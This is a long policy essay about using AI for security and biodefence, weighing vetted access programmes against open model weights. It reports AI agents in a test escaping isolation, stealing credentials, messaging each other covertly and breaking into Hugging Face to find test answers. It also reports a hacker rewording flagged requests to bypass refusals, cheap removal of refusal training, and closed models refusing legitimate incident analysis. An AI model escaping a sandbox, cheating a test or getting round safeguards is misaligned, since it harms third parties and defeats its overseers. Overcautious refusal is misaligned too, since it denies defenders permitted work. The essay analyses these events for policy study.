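The price of translating code has fallen very quickly. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *The Great Refactor*, a proposal to secure 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030 for about $100 million, or a dollar a line. In November 2026 somebody used AI agents to rewrite curl's 185,000 lines in Rust for a reported $8,600, less than five cents a line. At that price, 100 million lines would cost under $5 million, excluding review and maintenance.

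Stenberg is unimpressed. The agents had curl's documentation and thousands of its tests to work from, which many old programs lack. During the roughly three weeks the rewrite took, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still has. He also calculates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws the project confirmed in 2026. But that count doesn't weight flaws by severity, and September's serious flaw was a memory error.

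Writing new code in safer languages may be a better place to start than rewriting old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers did this and left most of the old code alone. Automatic rewriting then makes most sense for programs that have good tests and rarely change, so that the translation won't fall behind the original.

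### Biological defences

Laboratories can detect a new epidemic early by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and looking for unfamiliar viruses. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will have about 100 from that virus, and AI agents could compare them with all known genetic sequences. But the agents can't collect the samples or make sequencing machines.

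BioWatch, the American system for detecting biological attacks, has sampled the air in cities since 2003. Staff collect the filters by hand, and a result takes 12 to 36 hours. The US Government Accountability Office counted 149 positive results up to 2014, none of them linked to an attack. Agents could help investigators judge alarms faster, but somebody would still have to confirm them in a laboratory. Work on detection gives attackers little, apart from hints about what the system misses.

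Far-ultraviolet lamps kill airborne microbes at wavelengths that barely penetrate skin. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues tested five of them in a room-sized chamber with ordinary ventilation. The lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. Agents could help design cheaper lamps, but researchers still have to study their long-term safety and the ozone they produce, and someone has to manufacture and install them. Reusable respirators need even less research. Good ones exist, and governments mostly need to buy, store and distribute them. Neither product helps attackers, so both are worth funding even though automation adds little.

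Broad vaccines would protect against many strains or related viruses. In May 2025 the US government announced a $500 million programme to develop them. It planned to begin trials of a universal flu vaccine in 2026 and hoped for approval in 2029. Agents could propose many more candidates, but they can't shorten those trials. AI would help more if it also shortened manufacturing, or found early signs that reliably predict whether a vaccine will work. A model that predicts which parts of a virus the immune system will recognise could also help someone alter those parts.

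### Alignment and treaty hardware

Alignment research meets the criteria when someone has already found a trustworthy way to score solutions to the problem. Anthropic's agents did well on such problems, though some cheated. The same methods can also make models more capable. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a partial check. If researchers think a pattern of activity causes deception, they can suppress it and see whether the deception stops. An incomplete explanation can pass that test, so people still have to judge the explanation. A company can use a successful method in its next model within months.

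Hardware for verifying AI agreements would let governments confirm that a rival is keeping its promises without seeing its secrets. One design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure enclosure around each chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. Agents could search the design for weaknesses or help prove its software correct, but chipmakers would still have to build it and governments would have to agree on the rules. Even if every new chip had the device and the world's computing power doubled every year, older chips would still hold an eighth of the total after three years, enough for a large secret project.

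| Programme | Can a computer check the results? | Can many agents share the work? | Is it quick to deploy? | Does it help attackers little? | Gain from cheap automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | Flaws yes, repairs partly | Yes | Yes, once a maintainer accepts the repair | No | High, if someone pays for review |
| Proofs of correctness | Yes, against the specification | Mostly | Yes, for small components | Yes | High |
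| Rewriting in safe languages | Partly, through tests | Yes | Only if maintainers adopt it | Yes | Medium, high for stable code |
| Pathogen detection | Partly | Analysis only | No | Mostly | Medium |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps and respirators | No | Design only | No | Yes | Low |
| Broad vaccines | No | Design only | No | Partly | Low until testing gets faster |
| Alignment and interpretability | Known failures only | Yes | Yes | Partly | High for measurable failures, otherwise low |
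| Hardware for AI agreements | Designs partly | Design only | No | Mostly | Low to medium |

### What funders have chosen

*The Great Refactor* is one of the proposals in the Launch Sequence, a collection that the Institute for Progress published in 2025. Others cover pathogen detection and hardware-based verification. The institute looked for specific projects that companies have little reason to fund and that a government or donor could start soon, so its list fits the four criteria fairly well.

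The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) takes bigger scientific risks. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to prove that an AI system's actions would stay within safe limits, even when it controls a physical system such as an electricity grid. A computer can check such a proof, but the proof depends on a mathematical model of the grid, and engineers have to find out from experience whether the model is right. ARIA also funds work on drugs that would prepare the body's general defences against many respiratory viruses. These would be very valuable but, like any new drug, would take a long time to develop.

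Forethought would put much more effort into helping people think and cooperate. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends automated negotiation between laboratories or countries and assistants that help leaders understand fast-moving events, alongside tools aimed at particular risks. Its later *AI tools for strategic awareness* continues in the same direction. These tools do badly on the first criterion because nobody can quickly score advice about a one-off crisis. They could also help a government outmanoeuvre its neighbours.

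The disagreement is partly about where catastrophes come from. If they come from attackers exploiting known weaknesses, the institute's list is better because it would fix those weaknesses. If the greatest danger is that leaders misjudge a situation or fail to reach a deal, fixing those weaknesses won't prevent it. Cheap automation favours the institute's projects for now, which is a reason to do them first, but it doesn't show that Forethought is wrong about the danger.

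### Do these programmes need open weights?

Most defensive research needs cheap, dependable access to a good model more than it needs the model's weights. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, teams could choose between open-weight and commercial models. Two teams trained open-weight models for the task, but only one of them used those models in the final, according to Zhang and colleagues. Commercial models were more predictable and required less preparation. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their $50,000 in model credits, so free weights would not have saved them much.

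The contest also showed that a team doesn't always need the strongest model. Trail of Bits came second while avoiding the most expensive reasoning models, and Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running after others had failed. Standard automatic testing alone could have found about half of the planted flaws. Good software around an open model can therefore make up for some of the model's weakness, though probably not on the hardest flaws.

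Cost matters more outside the contest. Kilian and Ingram say that continuously scanning a large program with frontier models is too expensive for most open-source projects. A volunteer with free model weights would still have to pay for chips to run the model, so a donated scan may help more.

The argument for open weights is strongest when code or data must stay on site, as with a medical-device maker's source code or a power station's isolated control network. Defenders also need a model that will analyse an attack. Closed models refused to do this when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. Long projects also benefit from a model that doesn't change, so that a laboratory monitoring sewage for ten years knows a change in its results came from the sewage and not from a model update.

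Proofs are unusual because a checker can verify them regardless of which model wrote them. A defender can use a cheap open model for most steps and pay for a closed one when it gets stuck. A sound checker rejects false proofs even if the model has a hidden fault, so using Chinese models is much less of a worry here than for writing ordinary code. People would still have to write or check the specification.

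Outside alignment researchers need the weights of the models they study, but they can rent the agents that do the research. Vaccine designers mainly need permission to ask questions that biology filters block, which a developer could grant without publishing anything. Hardware for verifying treaties may be the clearest case for giving both sides the weights. American and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to trust results from a model that runs only on the other side's servers, but each could run the same published model and compare the results.

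## Can vetted access serve defenders without open release?

Vetted access can give established organisations most of what they need for planned security work, but it is less dependable in an emergency and excludes some people who maintain important software. The head start it gave defenders in 2026 was too short for open-source projects to fix most of the flaws the models found. Current schemes don't give alignment researchers the kinds of access that matter most to them.

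### How the schemes work

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the general idea and proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, instead of handing out copies. The developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from modifying it to get round the limits, both of which are much easier if nobody else has the weights.

A developer often can't tell from a request alone what it is for, so vetting adds a check on the user. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In over 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks it is hopeless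 to keep such models from criminals, but his example shows why a developer might want to know who its users are.

To join Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number and confirms that it uses security measures such as a second login step. Both describe the work they want to do. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users ask, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has similar checks and requires individuals to log in with a physical security key.

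| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks | Organisations (up to 75 users) | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations (up to 25 users) | None |
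| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, testing exploits | Organisations and individuals, with separate approval | None given |

Developers can relax a model's safeguards in two ways. They can remove the filters around it, which is the main difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users. They can also train a version that refuses less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

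The second method can make a large difference, according to OpenAI's own figures. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. Removing the outside filters, as Daybreak Blue does, raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Most defenders rarely need to make such requests, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for everyday defensive work.

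A developer can also provide the results of a model's work without giving access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a criminal can do much less with a patch than with the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf. This suits a small company with nobody able to use the model, but it only covers tasks that someone has planned for.

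### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of vetted access began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

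Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Experts checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious, and judged that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were serious. Garrity found that maintainers were more skeptical than the experts. Of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers agreed with that level for 51.3%.

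In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but this makes its totals hard to check. Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, though those tests measure more than the ability to find flaws.

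On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a press report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. But Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the 200 or so that Anthropic had admitted would be about 0.1% of the total.

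### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its products and cut the models off from the internet, except for an internal server from which they could install software.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software server, and it stopped working. OpenAI blocked the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July.

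The next day, the agents got onto the internet through another flaw in the same server. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others by leaving messages on the software server. The agents then uploaded datasets built to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the processes that handle its datasets and copied four private collections of code.

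Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first sent this material to leading closed models. The requests were full of real attack commands, so the providers' filters blocked them. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. They worked out what the intruder had reached, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

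Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) says it then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, too late for the first stage of the investigation.

Hugging Face doesn't say which closed models it tried, though ORF Middle East names Fable 5 as one of them. One of the attacking models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already sold to the public with its filters on. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security.

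Andrew Ng had a similar but less urgent problem. He asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had just released (*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol listed possible lines of attack and then refused to go further. With Fable 5, the software tried to switch to a weaker model. His team finished the review with two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng was also promoting OpenWorker, which he used to run them. He doesn't report what the open models found, so his account shows that they would do the review but not how well they did it.

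### Open weights or faster vetting?

Faster vetting would have solved Ng's problem. His team was checking its own code, which was already public, and nobody was attacking it. The team could have applied for access before starting, or waited a day or two. One security practitioner reported being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

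Hugging Face had less time. If it had applied for Defense Access on Monday 13 July, under Anthropic's current two-day target, it might have had an answer on Wednesday. An analysis that takes hours could have been finished by then. Hugging Face could have avoided the wait by joining beforehand, but few organisations expect to be attacked next. Both companies also warn that their safeguards may still block some legitimate work after approval.

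Vetting also doesn't keep defenders' data confidential. The attack records contained working credentials, and Hugging Face avoided sending them to anyone by running GLM-5.2 itself. Anthropic normally requires users of its programme to let it retain their data. It plans to let some organisations store the data in their own cloud accounts, but that option isn't available yet. In this case, sending the records to OpenAI would have given the evidence to the company whose models had carried out the attack.

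So the case supports having open weights available, but it doesn't show that every new model should be open. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records even though it was about six months behind the leading closed models overall. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. They can do that with models already public, though they may need stronger ones as attacks become more complex.

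### Who still can't get in

Volunteer maintainers and independent researchers can now apply to both companies, a clear improvement on the invitation-only start of Project Glasswing. But they need a paid plan and must prove their identity, and some of them contribute to open-source projects under a pseudonym. OpenAI also turns away anyone under 18. Anthropic's Red Team Access is closed to individuals, including experienced ones who write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

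A small security-testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm has to wait, however good its staff are. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, since Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, while Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 once partners had used their credits.

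Providers can also refuse applicants because of their location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Under the rules it published in October, Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and whether someone might divert the capability or force the applicant to share it. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every top-tier application with the US government, which showed in June that it could cut off foreign users altogether.

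Even approved users can lose access at a bad moment. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. On Anthropic's developer platform, if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 Red Team users, everyone loses access until it removes someone. A team could easily exceed the limit by calling in extra help during an attack.

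### Leaks and stolen accounts

A small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later.

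The more organisations a developer admits, the more likely one of them is to leak access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A developer running any scheme big enough for hundreds of thousands of defenders should expect leaks.

Criminals can also buy access. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes a trade in session tokens, small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a token doesn't need the password or the second login step, so the physical keys OpenAI requires may not help if malware copies the token after the user logs in. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes brokers who create false identities for people who can't open an account themselves. Both reports are about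 AI accounts in general, but an account with fewer safeguards should be worth more to a criminal.

These leaks are much less serious than publishing the weights, because the developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, and the records may show what the thief did. Anthropic also makes approved organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

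### The power to choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete partly on the quality of their tools, so a firm without the best model may lose customers to one that has it.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it vets, because it sells its own scanning product and decides which other companies may sell services built on the same model. Customers can't yet get approval for any product that lets its users instruct the model directly. Each of these rules may have a good safety reason, but a rejected company has no independent body to appeal to. It can apply to OpenAI instead, which is some protection as long as at least two companies have comparable models and different standards.

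When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who gets access, a role that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes for regulators. It would have no products of its own to protect, though it might take more than two days to decide.

### The head start and the repairs

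Vetted access is most useful if defenders can fix what they find before attackers have a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, was available to download.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reaches the first partners, until GLM-5.3's weights are public | Almost 5 months |
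| Mythos Preview reaches the second group, until GLM-5.3's weights are public | About 3 months |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, as of May | 2 weeks |
| Time to fix the serious open-source flaws found by May, at the pace of the first five months | Almost 4 years |

The head start may be less generous than the two-week average makes it look, because that average can presumably include only flaws that have already been patched. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The unpatched flaws will raise the average when maintainers fix them.

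The last row of the table is a rough calculation. In May, Anthropic estimated that its open-source scans had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. By September, its dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws of any severity, or about 84 a month. At that rate, repairing 3,900 flaws would take about 46 months. The true figure is probably lower, because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing the fix and the pace may have risen since the first weeks. Attackers won't find all the same flaws.

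Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source volunteers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The open-source repairs averaged fewer than three a day. The flaws weren't equally serious, but the biggest difference is that a company can tell its staff to fix a flaw at once, while a volunteer has to find the time.

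A head start of three to five months gave large companies time to do a great deal, but it was far too short for open-source software. Another few months would not have been enough without more people to check and repair flaws. Many defenders had no head start, because Anthropic didn't open Mythos-class models to individual applicants until October, more than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Those applicants got a stronger model than GLM-5.3, but attackers had already started searching for flaws.

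### What alignment researchers would need

For security, a hospital can make do with a patch, but an alignment researcher studies the model itself, so a scanning tool's output is no use. The security tiers change which requests a model will answer, but they don't let anyone examine its internals. Researchers outside the companies would need four more things.

The first is access to the model's internal activity. A company could let researchers submit code that runs on its servers and records or alters this activity, and could limit how much data they take away.

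Researchers also need to fine-tune the model, sometimes on harmful data, as in studies of emergent misalignment. A company's filters would probably reject such data, so the researchers would need an exemption. The company would then have to restrict access to the resulting model. It should also keep the original version available for some years so other groups can repeat the experiment.

Computing power is a bigger problem with vetted access than with open weights. A university can run a downloaded model on any chips it can afford. If the model never leaves the company, the company would have to supply the computing and would decide how large an experiment could be. A fixed computing allowance, agreed in advance, would stop the company from cutting off a study whose early results it disliked.

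Finally, researchers need the freedom to publish. Companies have some legitimate secrets, but they also have an interest in hiding embarrassing results, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these explains a redaction like those in METR's report on Anthropic. The 90-day convention for publishing software flaws is a workable compromise. A similar deadline could apply to alignment research, with exceptions only for details that would help someone misuse or copy the model.

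No scheme in the autumn of 2026 appears to offer all four. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports people who build tests for its models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government testing institutes so they could measure its hacking ability and safeguards. Such institutes can see models that the public can't, but their access doesn't extend to universities. The most relevant arrangement for alignment came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. They planned to publish their findings along with the terms of the work.

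That assessment covered a single incident, and OpenAI chose the assessors. OpenAI has also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, and closed it to research. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from running new experiments on one of the clearest examples of a model acting against its developer's wishes.

Vetting is harder for research-automating models than in security. A company can check whether a security tester owns a system or has found flaws before, but no certificate shows that someone will use a research-automating model to make AI safer and not just more capable. The restrictions on current public models aren't designed to make this distinction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of scientific research tasks on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public already has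 nearly all of that ability. Outsiders lack access to the model's internals and the right to report what they find, and the companies that control both might be embarrassed by the findings. A government institute could choose the researchers and enforce a publication deadline while the company kept the weights.

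## Can open release be delayed or made safer?

Delaying an open release helps if people use the time to fix software that the model could attack, but two weeks is too short for most open-source projects to do this. Developers can also keep some dangerous knowledge out of the weights, though this works better for biology than for hacking and may not work at all for research skill.

### Z.ai's two weeks

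When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave the model to selected security partners and promised to release the weights to everyone else in about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner works for Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that has written safety guidance with Z.ai. He told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was holding back weights for safety reasons.

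Z.ai said it would use the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and that engineers at the hosting company Vercel tested GLM-5.3 as a bug scanner. Vercel's chief executive expected the model's low price to help defenders.

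The 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects that Z.ai listed at the launch came from several groups. *GLM-5.3*, on the site Noze, counted 1,364 (56%) from one security firm, Clouditera, and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University. As of 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them. The other 2,383 were still under embargo, which usually means users don't yet have a fix. Unless maintainers repaired them unusually fast, most were still unfixed when the weights came out, and anyone could then look for them by running the same model on the same projects.

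The screening and monitoring ran on Z.ai's servers, so they didn't apply to downloaded copies. According to Axios, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with a downloaded copy. The refusal training was part of the weights, but Fasano and colleagues easily got round it. The delay also seems not to have covered GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version that Anthropic later used to attack Chrome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights while the full model's were still pending.

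The licence for Z.ai's full model requires the largest hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially, according to a second Noze article, *GLM-5.3*. For nearly everyone else, the licence is about as permissive as ordinary open-source licences.

The critics Reuters cited objected more to the safeguards than to the length of the delay, but two weeks is also hard to justify as enough time for repairs. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) notes that the security mailing lists it was addressed to allow an embargo of at most 14 days. That limit is for a single reported flaw, while Z.ai's delay had to cover thousands. The usual 90-day disclosure period would have delayed the release of the weights until 12 November.

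### A fixed delay, or a delay until repairs are done

A rule could require developers to wait a set number of months after defenders first get a closed model before publishing the weights of a model with the same ability. Mythos Preview, which builds complete exploits about as often as GLM-5.3, reached its first partners on 7 April. A six-month rule would have delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights until 7 October, and a twelve-month rule until April 2027.

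The open-weight lag already gives defenders a delay of this kind, which UK AISI describes as preparation time. In April, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a lag of 6 to 18 months, his estimate at the time, was "a good balance" between safety and openness. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking are mostly under 6 months, so a fixed rule could restore the delay he welcomed, though he didn't propose such a rule.

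A fixed delay is easy to understand but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide when two models have the same ability, and different tests give different answers. The start date matters too. If the six-month delay ran from June, when the public got access to Fable 5, GLM-5.3 would have had to wait until December. A company with closed models could also keep a new ability secret, and then the delay would never start.

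AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* discusses delaying the public release of AI models in general. It suggests that keeping a large gap between internal and public models might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, because it would give defenders the biggest possible advantage. But it argues that if the worst dangers come from technologies that future superintelligences invent, the world's general readiness matters more than any particular defence, and delaying public access could do harm. A long delay would also leave outside researchers further behind the companies they are trying to check.

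The other kind of rule depends on what defenders have done with the time. The American company Thinking Machines, which published its Inkling models in July, comes closest to proposing one. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that a developer start with limited access for defenders, move to monitored public access, and publish the weights only when the evidence about the model and the state of defences supports it. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would profit from this stage. The company hasn't yet decided how to measure readiness or what evidence would be enough.

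The number of repaired flaws can mislead as a measure of progress. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, up from 1,596 and 97 in May. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. A release rule could therefore show progress or decline, depending on whether it used the share patched or the backlog.

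Between those dates, maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. The table shows how many of the 2,383 flaws under embargo they could repair during delays of different lengths, assuming that all the flaws are real and the pace is steady:

| Delay | 3 repairs a day | 10 repairs a day | 30 repairs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 42 | 140 | 420 |
| 90 days | 270 | 900 | All, by day 80 |
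| 6 months | About 550 | About 1,800 | All, by day 80 |

Two weeks at 30 repairs a day would fix more flaws than 90 days at three a day. Unlike a fixed delay, a rule that tied release to repairs would give a developer that wants to publish a reason to pay for reviewers and patches. But it would also reward the developer for searching less thoroughly, because undiscovered flaws wouldn't count. An independent team could avoid this by choosing which projects to search and running the search itself. The rule would also need a time limit so that one unresponsive maintainer couldn't block a release forever.

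Regulators should count a flaw as fixed only when most users have installed the patch. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 can turn a published patch into an attack before users get the update. If a developer released the model's weights on the day maintainers published hundreds of patches, attackers could use the model to work out the flaws from the patches and attack users who hadn't yet updated.

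### Safeguards inside the weights

Some safeguards change what the model knows or how it learns, so they stay in place when someone downloads it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data appears to be the most durable of these. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

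The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to relearning that knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning usually removes refusals quickly because the withheld knowledge is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to be taught the subject from the beginning.

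However, a filtered model can still use the documents left out of its training data if someone gives them to it. Tse and colleagues point out that a search tool can supply the same material. This matters especially for research-automating models, because their work includes finding and reading papers. Filtering probably does more to stop a beginner who doesn't know what to look for than a trained biologist who already has the relevant papers.

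Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss.

A second method, unlearning, is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on questions about, say, dangerous viruses but keeps its other abilities. In practice this tends to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the leading unlearning methods. Researchers also recovered the knowledge by altering particular patterns in the model's internal activity.

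Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for such attacks. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. Developers aim to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training a new model. Nobody has done this reliably, and an attacker can try a method that the developer didn't simulate. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make this expensive.

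Extra cost deters a lone attacker more than a group that shares its results. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200. If better training made this a hundred times as expensive, the team would need $120,000. But the team could then publish the modified model, and if 10,000 people downloaded it, the cost would average $12 per download.

Researchers are also trying to train selected skills into separate parts of a model, so that a developer can leave those parts out of the release. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after authorised decryption. Nobody has yet shown that either works for a model near the frontier.

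### Why hacking and research skill are harder to remove

Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which materials and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning, so a developer can look for those documents and remove them from the training data. Hacking depends much more on a general understanding of programs, which any good coding model needs. A text that explains how to fix a flaw usually also explains how to exploit it.

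GLM-5.3 shows another difficulty with filtering the original training data, because all its improvements over GLM-5.2 came from later training, not from new documents in that data. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and that the number of ExploitGym tasks it solved in two hours rose from 29 to 105, out of 869. To prevent these gains, a filter would have had to remove whatever in the original data made them possible.

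Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected", although the company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the model became better at building exploits than the company had intended. Z.ai could have left the security exercises out of training, but defenders would then have had a weaker model, and someone else could add similar exercises later because, unlike biology experiments, they need only a computer.

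Research skill may be the hardest to remove, because no particular set of documents teaches it and it draws on the same general abilities that ordinary customers pay for. The training that improved GLM-5.3's hacking also raised its score on PostTrainBench, the test of AI research. A developer could remove machine learning papers from the training data, but an agent could find them online, and safety researchers would lose a useful assistant. Filtering also can't separate the skill of making a model safer from the skill of making it more powerful when both use the same experiments.

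### Testing for the worst case

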